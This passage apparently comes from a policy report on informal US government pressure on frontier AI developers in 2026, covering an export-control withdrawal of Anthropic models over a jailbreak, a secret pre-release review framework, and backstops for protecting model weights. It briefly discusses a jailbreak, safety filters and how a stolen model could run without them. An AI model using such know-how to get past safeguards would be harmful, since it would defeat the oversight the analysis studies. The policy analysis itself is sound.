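Jerry Brito, a critic of Wu, argued in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that a company that gives in to an agency's threat loses the chance to comment on the rule or challenge it in court. The law professor Lars Noah had earlier described how agencies extract concessions that they have no power to order. Nathan Cortez, another of Wu's critics, doubted in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that informal rules give way to formal ones as an industry matures. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, issued a draft policy on medical software in the late 1980s and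 withdrew it in 2005 without making it final.

The events of June 2026 fit Wu's conditions well. Anthropic's new model could find software flaws better than almost any human, no existing rule covered it, and Congress was months or years from passing one. A letter was the only quick tool available. But a warning works as regulation only if companies can learn from it what to do. The letter to search engines told a whole industry how to behave, whereas Commerce wrote secretly to one company, which says the letter did not give the details of the concern.

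### Where the courts draw the line

American courts allow officials to persuade but not to coerce when speech is at stake. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban books.

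The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated offences if they stopped doing business with the group. The justices held unanimously that the NRA could sue, because an official may criticise a group but may not use regulatory power to punish its views through other companies. To decide whether an official has done so, judges consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

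Winning such a case is hard. When the gun group's case returned to an appeals court, the court found Vullo immune from the claim. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court turned away people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts, because they could not show that the pressure had caused the removals. A developer that gave way to a quiet request would also struggle to prove that it had no choice.

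None of this would stop an official from pressing a developer to guard its model weights better, because better security doesn't suppress anyone's speech. Officials could still get into trouble if they singled out a company for its views. Once a court has found, as Lin did, that the government retaliated against a developer, that developer can portray even a sensible security demand as revenge. The clearest way for officials to avoid that suspicion is to ask the same thing of every developer.

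### Did the pressure follow conduct?

Responsive regulation justifies a heavy sanction if the regulator warned the firm, the firm failed to respond, and the regulator relents once the firm reforms. By the administration's account, these conditions were met: officials asked Anthropic to fix a fault, it refused, they escalated, and they lifted the controls once it had trained a better filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new filter blocks the technique over 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

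Other facts fit less well. The sanction came three days after the release and within hours of the first calls, with no intermediate step between a request and the loss of the product. Commerce reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made the controls look like part of the older quarrel. Allies of the administration denied any connection.

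The treatment of the two companies is a rough test of whether cooperation paid:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before release | Months of work with officials, but a dispute over the flaw afterwards | Preview of the model and plans |
| Government's step | Licence needed for any foreign user | Request for a limited release |
| Who could use it | Nobody at first, then selected American users of Mythos | About 20 organisations at first |
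| Time until the restriction ended | 18 days | 13 days |

OpenAI did better, since it kept some customers and avoided a public humiliation. But although it cooperated, it still had to hold back its best product for nearly as long. A developer looking at these two cases would conclude that talking to officials early helps, but would learn nothing about how well either company protected its weights.

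That matters because the pressure was strong enough to justify spending on real security. If a new model earns its developer $20 million a day, an 18-day withdrawal would cost $360 million in lost sales. The isolated network discussed earlier needed $30 million of outside pressure to be worth building, and the threat of a federal statute supplied perhaps $13 million. If building the network cut the chance of a withdrawal from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would save the developer $36 million on average, more than the $30 million needed. If the chance stayed at 20 percent, the threat of withdrawal would add nothing to the case for building it. In June 2026 officials gave developers no reason to think that a better-guarded network would make a withdrawal less likely.

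### Could a developer tell how to end it?

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company had to negotiate to find out what the government required. In the days after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged Commerce to explain publicly what the threat was and what steps would remove it. Instead, the company's technical staff went to Washington and held daily meetings until both sides were satisfied. The terms of the release were broad, and the phrase "if circumstances change" covers events outside Anthropic's control.

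Anthropic itself pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so a government has no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the company proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. This is a good example of what Wu hoped threats might lead to, since a crisis prompted companies to write a rule that officials could later adopt. However, the rule covers only jailbreaks, and it is being written by the companies it would bind.

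### Cooperation or caution

The pressure produced more promises of cooperation. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, significant computing power for testing, and staff for joint research. It had already been working with officials on testing for nearly two years, so some of this cooperation was not new. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI was helping to design a repeatable process for future releases.

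However, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce. Both companies said publicly that they did not want releases to work this way, although Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statute. It is unclear whether they will remain as open once officials turn their attention elsewhere, and the second letter to search engines is a reason for doubt.

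The way the case began may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses. Amazon's researchers found one in a partner's product, and within days that product was off the market worldwide. Developers may now be warier about whom they invite to test their models, and testers may hesitate to tell the government what they find. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and Anthropic responded by opening a new programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks. The risk is greater for weight security, which depends more on people reporting weaknesses.

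### A stolen copy has no filters

The argument in June was only about what people could do with a model through its owner's service. Fable's most important filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, the thief would also have the hacking ability that the government was trying to keep from foreign attackers. The two weeks of work on a better filter did not protect against this.

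The executive order is only slightly more helpful. Its statement of policy mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order includes no request that developers improve their defences. It requires safeguards against hackers and insiders where the government gets early access to a model, which would matter if agencies ever held copies of the weights. It also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which would help developers along with everyone else. Limits on a release may also slow the spread of hacking tools, leaving developers with fewer capable attackers for a while.

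Commerce had its greatest leverage over Anthropic in the last week of June, while the models were still off the market. The published commitments from that time cover testing, jailbreaks, misuse and research. They also mention a shared "security and evaluation standard", which could include protecting weights, but Anthropic promised no specific defence against theft.

Export law would fit model weights better than model answers. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest case because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a developer lets a foreign employee handle them, which might reduce the risk from insiders. But many of the researchers American developers rely on are foreign, including some who would have to fix the problems officials worry about. A licence requirement would also not, by itself, stop someone from stealing the weights.

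## What does secrecy do to shared rule-making?

At the end of July 2026, after a summer of bargaining case by case with Anthropic and OpenAI, the Trump administration finished a written framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release, but it has refused to publish the framework. Protecting AI models always requires some secrecy, for example about weaknesses in a developer's network. But co-regulation and responsive regulation both depend on outsiders knowing certain things, and a government can easily hide those too.

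### What outsiders need to know

A firm has to know the standard before it can meet it, and it will resent the cost less if it can see that its competitors are held to the same standard. For a penalty to deter other firms, they have to know whom the regulator punished and why. Shimshack and Ward found that plants responded to a neighbour's fine nearly as strongly as the fined plant did, which can only happen if they hear about it. A third party, such as the public interest groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, needs enough evidence to notice when the regulator has grown too close to the firm.

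Some information would help a thief. A report on a staged break-in shows how the testers got in, and a warning about a foreign hacking group may reveal how an intelligence agency was watching it. Developers also have designs that rivals would like to copy, such as how they link thousands of chips to train a model.

The standard itself rarely needs to be secret. The NSA approves the AES encryption method for top secret files even though its design is public, because its security depends on keeping the key secret. The Pentagon's 110 security requirements for contractors are also public. A rule that prescribes exact measures reveals more. TSA restricted access to its detailed pipeline order of July 2021 but published the more flexible 2022 version.

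Governments also withhold information that would be of little use to a spy, such as how long a review may last, which official decides, how a company can appeal and which law authorizes the process.

### A framework few people have read

Executive Order 14409 classified both the threshold at which the American review covers a model and the NSA's hacking test. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not say the framework built around the test should be classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret test with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. A developer selling in Europe knows to expect the strictest duties if it trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

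Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August, officials discussed the resulting version with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Google also attended, but cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework itself was discussed.

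Most public knowledge of the terms comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes models with published weights. During the review, models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. These are the only known terms relevant to weight theft, and outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

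The arguments for secrecy are much better for some parts of the system than for others:

| What the government withheld | Possible reason | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking test | Developers could train a model to do badly on it | Very |
| The threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Fairly |
| Definitions, deadlines and procedure | Publishing them might expose how officials test models | Barely |
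| Names of the "trusted partners" that get models early | They come from confidential customer lists | Fairly, but not for the criteria |
| The legal basis | Lawyers' advice to the government is private | Barely, since officials can cite a law without publishing the advice |

### The government's reasons

In the first official explanation, a White House official told Axios that the government need not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wants to know which companies take part and what law the framework rests on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework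 has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

On 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records that mattered most, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The records include the seven-page framework itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials said disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". They also cited commercial confidentiality, the president's right to private advice, and a law protecting information that companies share about cyber threats.

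The national security ground fits poorly with the remark in August, because that exemption covers only classified information. Perhaps officials classified the framework later, or the official who made the remark spoke imprecisely. The claim about private advice is also open to doubt. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that agencies can't use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide a policy they have adopted, though presidents' own communications get more protection. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these grounds by early November.

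### What senators and critics asked for

Five Democratic senators asked nine questions in a letter dated 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standard would justify restricting a model, which law allowed it, whether independent experts could help design the tests, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials record changes that they informally ask a developer to make under threat of export controls. The senators requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

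Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump in September. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and procedure published. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks for a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. None of these requests would require the NSA to reveal its test.

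### What rivals can't learn

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a security control or risk a $100 million penalty for leaving it out. It expects the regulator to find the gap, but doesn't know whether the regulator is tough and punishes 60 percent of gaps, or lax and punishes 10 percent. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its expected penalty is $35 million, which is less than the control costs, so it skips the control.

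If the company hears that the regulator has punished a rival for the same gap, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the regulator is tough to 86 percent. Its expected loss then rises to about $53 million, which makes the control worth buying. If it hears instead that the regulator let the rival off, its expected loss falls to about $25 million. If the regulator keeps every case secret, the expected loss stays at $35 million. Secrecy therefore wastes much of a tough regulator's effort and makes a lax regulator look tougher than it is.

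A sanction might not stay secret for long, because there are only a handful of developers and their staff often change jobs. But rumours are an unreliable way to learn why the regulator acted. In June everyone could see that Anthropic's models had been withdrawn, yet Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. A sanction for weak security would be less visible than the withdrawal of a popular product.

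### Smaller firms and uncleared staff

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that officials did not brief might have to decide whether to join the review without seeing its terms. Some open-weight developers don't know whether they may submit a model. They worry that customers will prefer products that the government seems to have approved, and the coalition's letter warned that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories. Exclusion could also help smaller firms, because a developer that skips the review avoids a delay of up to 30 days. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

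Secrecy also divides people within a company. American security clearances take months and generally require citizenship, and many researchers at frontier developers are foreign. If a government team found a flaw and classified its report, a cleared manager might have to tell an uncleared engineer to rebuild a server without saying what was wrong. The engineer could easily rebuild it with the same flaw.

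### Favouritism and capture

Regulators need developers' knowledge, so it was reasonable for three developers to comment on the White House's draft. The EU's drafters also consulted the companies, but the EU published its drafts and took comments from hundreds of other people, so critics could see what had changed and ask who had wanted it. The White House published no draft. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

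Most of the other 28 withheld documents that Bot Mutiny lists by date and type are emails telling laboratories which trusted partners could have a model early. A security company or bank would gain a good deal from having a powerful hacking model a few weeks before its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving one party's national committee as a partner and not the other's, or holding back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. There is no public evidence of either abuse, but a fair process and an abused one would look the same from outside.

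Secrecy can hide overly harsh treatment of companies as easily as favours to them. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer, who worries more about heavy regulation than about capture, expects the closed process to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules.

### Is anyone being pressed to do anything?

A threat can influence a developer without the public knowing about it. Vagueness may even help a weak regulator, as it helped the British water inspectors who bluffed about their powers. But Congress can't decide whether voluntary cooperation is enough, and voters can't judge Congress, if they can't tell whether officials ask anything difficult of the companies.

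Secrecy matters most where the subject is security itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directed the NSA and several departments to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and technical support, which SL4 and SL5 would need. If all of it happens in secret, the public can't tell whether the partnership is active. The same briefing warns that the sensitive model details agencies collect could themselves attract hackers, so outsiders also have an interest in how well the government protects those details.

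The administration may have reduced what the public learned from earlier partnerships too. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote in another U.S. Senate letter (2026) about reports that officials had told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. By publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI had helped businesses decide whether to use them. Foreign governments are also uncertain. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework would prevent developers from sharing models with them.

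### The case for confidentiality

People admit more when they don't expect it to become public. Nuclear operators let their peers see embarrassing faults partly because INPO keeps its reports confidential. An AI developer that showed a regulator its worst security weakness would want the same assurance, because it would fear thieves as much as bad publicity.

Some evidence suggests that publicity changes what people say. In 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish word-for-word transcripts of its meetings after five years. Many members had not known the records existed. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after the change. They found that less experienced members became more conformist but also better prepared, and judged the second effect to be larger. Central bankers differ from companies disclosing faults,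 but the result suggests that delayed publication reduces candour less than people might fear.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic publicly called its own security inadequate, so publicity doesn't always prevent frankness. But an inspector would need far more detail than the company could safely publish. The need for candour is a good reason to keep a developer's admissions confidential, but not to hide the rules by which officials judge them.

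### Remedies that governments have used

The closest precedent for publishing the framework is the US government's procedure for handling software flaws. When agencies find a flaw, they have to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it for spying. The government kept the procedure largely secret until a civil liberties group sued for it. In 2017 the White House published a charter naming the agencies that take part and the factors they weigh, but individual decisions stayed classified. These agencies overlap heavily with those behind the 2026 framework, and their decisions are at least as sensitive.

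Nuclear security offers a model for reporting security test results. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report each year on its mock attacks on power plants, in a classified version and a public one that gives totals without naming the plants. This works less well for frontier AI, which has only about five developers, compared with more than 50 nuclear sites. If officials announced that one developer in five had failed a test, journalists would soon guess which. A regulator could instead publish the number of tests over several years and the average time developers took to make repairs.

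Totals can also mislead. The government has said that it disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. Similarly, the number of security gaps that developers repaired would mean little without the number they left open.

Some questions need someone who can read the secret material and report on it publicly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members have clearances but are outside the intelligence agencies, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. A similar board could say whether the government was testing developers' defences seriously, without describing those defences. Its members would need protection from dismissal,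 which the oversight board's members lacked. Trump dismissed the three Democrats on that board in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, can also read classified files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to a secret court to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. The inspectors general at the NSA and the Commerce Department could check whether officials treat developers alike. They are less help with the national cyber director, who holds many of the withheld records, because White House offices have no inspector general. Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate those who sued.

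Reporting to congressional committees keeps secrets from the public while informing people with power over budgets and laws. But lawmakers need their experts with them to evaluate what they hear. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about a secret surveillance programme but could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate it. A senator hearing about a developer's SL4 defences without a cleared engineer present would be in much the same position.

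A regulator can also publish later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, tells the manufacturer first and normally publishes after 90 days, even if the manufacturer has done nothing. Manufacturers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though the deadline may not be the only reason. Rebuilding the network around a set of model weights takes longer than fixing a program, so a regulator would have to allow more time. It could publish a short account of each security gap once the developer had closed it. Publishing a gap that was still open would help thieves, so the regulator could report any gap open after a year to a committee with security clearance.

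## What backstop would keep security partnerships from eroding?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for 18 days, but this gave developers no lasting reason to spend $50 million on a better-guarded network. To give them one, a backstop would have to outlast an election. It should also respond to what each firm does about security, so that good work is rewarded. Officials must be able to use it without crippling the firm, or nobody will believe they would use it. It shouldn't cost more than the extra security is worth. The June order, which one department imposed and lifted, did badly on most of these criteria.

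### RAND's four options

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues compares security rules for chemical plants, nuclear plants, the power grid, payment cards, health records, cloud services, defence contractors' files and classified work. They count seven regimes, though this list has eight. They conclude that a regime needs four elements to work, and that security suffers when any one is weak.

A regime needs a body in charge with enough authority and staff. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation ran voluntary standards for the power grid for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for the power to penalise companies and got it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. A regime also needs clear security requirements and a way to verify that firms meet them. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess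 their own protection of patients' records, and found widespread failures when it began auditing a sample. Finally, a regime needs enforcement. Regulators in these regimes used penalties sparingly and usually began by having the firm write a plan to fix the problem, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four options for AI:

| Option | Legal basis | Harshest sanction | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
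|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Act of Congress | Halt to training or deployment | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | White House guidance and purchasing rules | Loss of federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Agreement among developers | Loss of certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | None | None | Low | Low | Light |

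Under the first option, the strictest duties would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers would write a plan for withstanding state attackers, and government teams would try to break in. A developer might get 30 days to fix a critical fault. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it $10 million plus $5 million a day. After eight days, the fine would equal the cost of the $50 million network.

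The researchers suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million. The network in the earlier example needed $30 million of outside pressure, so the threat of a halt would have to supply the other $20 million.

The ratings do not reflect whether an option would survive a change of government. Authorisation for federal use looks weak on this point because it rests on White House guidance. Mitch and colleagues based it on a 2022 memorandum about secure software, which the Trump administration withdrew in January 2026. An industry consortium would not depend on elections, but its main sanction would be publicising its members' failures, which could discourage developers from joining.

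### A default rule that a good plan can replace

Voluntary agreements tend to weaken after signing. A legislature can reduce this risk by first passing a law that exempts firms with an acceptable plan of their own.

Germany used this kind of backstop for packaging waste. An ordinance of 1991 required shops and manufacturers to take back used packaging from customers. It exempted firms that joined a nationwide collection scheme, as long as the scheme met recycling targets and had state governments' approval. Industry set up a company to run household collections of packaging marked with a green dot. Packaging use fell by roughly a tenth over the next few years. But the scheme was expensive and nearly went bankrupt in 1993, partly because many firms printed the green dot without paying the full fee.

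Congress could similarly require every frontier developer to protect its weights to a fixed standard of roughly SL3. A developer with its own approved plan would be exempt as long as it followed the plan. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the White House accord legal force. The accord's audits could become part of such a plan if they covered theft. The default should be specific, like the German one and unlike the EU's duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity.

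In the earlier example, a developer promised $40 million of security work but broke its promise because it saw only a one-in-five chance that the government would notice and revive the mandate. Suppose instead that the $100 million mandate is already law, and that inspectors notice a broken promise half the time. If the mandate would apply a year later, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $40 million. Adding the developer's $15 million private benefit from the work gives $55 million, which is more than the $40 million the work costs, so the developer does better by keeping its promise.

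A default rule needs staff who can judge plans and someone willing to enforce the rule. A president who dislikes the law can leave it unenforced. Congress can reduce this risk by letting others enforce the law too. For example, the federal law on children's online privacy allows state attorneys general to sue.

### Deadlines that need no vote

American law on hazardous waste shows how a deadline can change an industry's incentives. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress set for it. In 1984 Congress set a series of dates on which it would become illegal to put untreated hazardous waste in the ground, unless the EPA had issued treatment standards by then. A total ban would have been much worse for industry than a treatment standard, so companies no longer gained from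 delay. The EPA signed the last main set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the final ban was due.

A law on weight security could make RAND's list of SL3 measures binding after 18 months unless the regulator has issued something better. But the regulator could miss the date, leaving developers bound by an outdated list. Such a deadline would also treat careful and careless developers alike.

A trigger can depend on results instead of a date, but then people can dispute the results. Under the German ordinance, shops would have to charge a deposit on throwaway drinks containers if refillable ones fell below 72 percent of the market. The share fell below that level in 1997, but the deposit did not begin until January 2003, after repeat surveys and lawsuits. A network's ability to stop a foreign intelligence service is much harder to measure than the market share of refillable bottles.

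Deadlines can also remove a backstop, as in 2023, when the law behind the American chemical plant programme expired.

### Privileges that a firm can lose

A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties or lawsuits while it follows an approved scheme. Under the law on children's online privacy, a website that follows guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts as complying with the FTC's rule. The organisations that run these schemes have to check their members. The FTC first removed an organisation from its approved list in 2021, about twenty years after it approved the first one. FTC staff had warned that the organisation, Aristotle, might not be monitoring its members properly. A single removal in that time could mean that the schemes worked well or that the FTC rarely checked them.

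The law could protect a developer from some lawsuits over stolen weights as long as the developer passed a yearly staged break-in. Ending this protection after a failed test would be easier to defend in public than imposing a large fine. But people harmed by a stolen model might be unable to sue, and the protection would be worth little to developers unless courts would otherwise hold them liable.

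The government can also refuse to buy from firms that don't meet its standards. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for American agencies, can suspend or revoke a provider's authorisation. But Mitch and colleagues report that its approvals were so slow that some agencies used unauthorised services. A customer that badly needs the product may not insist on its own conditions. Developers can also manage without some government business, as Anthropic did when it kept selling Claude to other customers after the Pentagon excluded it.

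### Compulsory reporting under a voluntary scheme

In 1991 the EPA asked thousands of companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. About 1,300 joined voluntarily, but the law already required large factories to report their releases. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Researchers have since disagreed about how much the programme contributed, because releases were already falling when it began and separate rules were phasing out two of the chemicals. They could study the question because companies that stayed out also had to report.

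The law could require every frontier developer, whether or not it belonged to a partnership, to report unauthorised access to its model weights and the results of staged attempts to steal them. A developer that left a partnership would lose the government's help but would still have to report to it. The results of the staged attempts would probably be more useful than the reports of unauthorised access, since some thefts would go unnoticed.

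### How the devices compare

| Device | Outlasts an election? | Responds to a firm's conduct? | Usable without crippling the firm? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or letter | No | Only if officials choose | Not in June 2026 | Uncertainty for every developer |
| Default rule with approved plans | Yes, if someone enforces it | Yes | Yes | Staff who can judge plans |
| Automatic deadline | Yes | No | Depends on the rule | Risk of an outdated rule |
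| Safe harbour | Yes, if in a statute | Yes | Yes | Fewer rights for people harmed |
| Contract condition | Only if in a statute | Yes | Usually | Delays, and small firms that give up |
| Compulsory reporting | Yes, if in a statute | Reveals it but doesn't punish it | Yes | Paperwork, and reports that thieves would like to read |

A default rule with approved plans does best, but without tests and compulsory reports, officials could not tell who was following their plan. The best backstop would probably combine the default rule, tests and compulsory reports, with a fixed date for the default to take effect. The regulator would still need a response stronger than a friendly warning but milder than the full default.

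### An illustrative pyramid for model weights

The following steps illustrate how a regulator could respond to one developer's conduct. No government has adopted them, and the time limits are guesses, except for the 30 and 90 days, which come from the RAND study. A five-member board, like the one Mitch and colleagues propose, could make the more serious decisions. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them.

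| Step | What happens | What moves a developer to the next step | Who decides to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared briefings | The government warns developers about attackers and tests their defences every year | Testers manage to copy a dummy weights file, or find that a promised control is missing | The agency's test team |
| 2. Private repair notice | The developer has 30 days to fix critical faults and 90 days for others | It misses the deadline, or a repeat test succeeds | The agency's technical staff |
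| 3. Corrective plan | The developer agrees a dated plan and reports on it every month | It misses a date in the plan without a good reason | The board |
| 4. Public notice | The agency names the developer, fines it daily and applies the default rule | A critical fault is still open after 60 days | The board, with a court's approval |
| 5. Limits on release | The developer can't release a more capable model or copy weights to new sites | The fault is still open after another 60 days | A court, at the board's request |
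| 6. Limits on training | The developer can't train a more capable model until it passes a new test | | |

Most of what governments and developers do now belongs at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. In April 2026 OpenAI called for faster exchange of threat intelligence through existing government channels, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Developers would have more reason to take part if briefings continued after a test went badly.

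Suppose that testers reach the dummy file in March through a supplier's account. The developer closes the account, but in May the testers get in through another supplier. The developer agrees to isolate the weights by September, then moves the engineers to a product launch and misses the date. In October the agency publicly names the developer, without describing the fault, and fines it $1 million a day, the maximum in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. If the repairs take another month, the fines come to $30 million, which is how much outside pressure it took to get the weights isolated.

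After a successful retest, the developer would go back to the first step and the fines would stop. Lying to testers or hiding a break-in would move a developer straight to public notice. A theft alone would not move a developer up a step.

Stopping releases or training would be drastic, but recent events suggest that developers could survive a short interruption. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, though other news in Amodei's essay may explain the rise. A regulator's order might come at a worse time than the one Anthropic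 chose, but if a company can bear a six-week delay, a government can credibly threaten to impose one.

A limit on training also addresses theft better than a recall does. Neither protects the weights a developer already has, but a training limit keeps a developer with known security faults from creating a model that would be even more valuable to a thief.

### What developers have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for laws that would bind them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders and to report unauthorised access to them. Outside assessors would periodically review security. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release but could not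 block it.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so developers would gain from a slow or understaffed agency. Under the hazardous waste law, by contrast, industry suffered if the agency was late. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, state laws such as California's would lose force with nothing ready to replace them.

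Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), from the same month, goes further on theft. It would require large developers to maintain a security programme, run regular staged break-ins, tell an agency what kinds of faults they found, and report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it. The agency could seek to stop a developer from deploying further models, but only for listed violations, which concern missing or inadequate evaluations and models that are dangerous as deployed. Civil penalties would cover failures to evaluate, to publish a safety framework and to report incidents. Neither the listed violations nor the penalties expressly cover poor protection of weights, although a developer could be penalised for lying about its security programme.

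Anthropic's later draft bill, which leaked in October, was weaker. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have deferred to the department's judgement. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves. Hashim criticised these weaknesses but thought the provisions on companies' security were good. The draft would also have overridden state laws like California's, which the June framework opposed doing without a rigorous federal regime. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change.

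The plan that Amodei published on 30 November is the most ambitious of these. In June, he had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The government could block a training run as well as a release, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Amodei would tie this power to capability thresholds, so a developer could not pass a given level without matching safety and security. Companies would also have to assess models when they began training them or using them internally, partly because someone could steal an unreleased model.

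This comes closer to the top of the pyramid above than anything else in the developers' plans. It would give a developer a strong reason to improve its security before training a better model. How well it protected weights would depend on what "matching" security meant, and a regulator would need a test for that. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which would make the backstop less dependent on the federal government.

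OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day that called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that the leaders named no enforcer. Amodei's plan has little support so far, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

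### Small firms and foreign rivals

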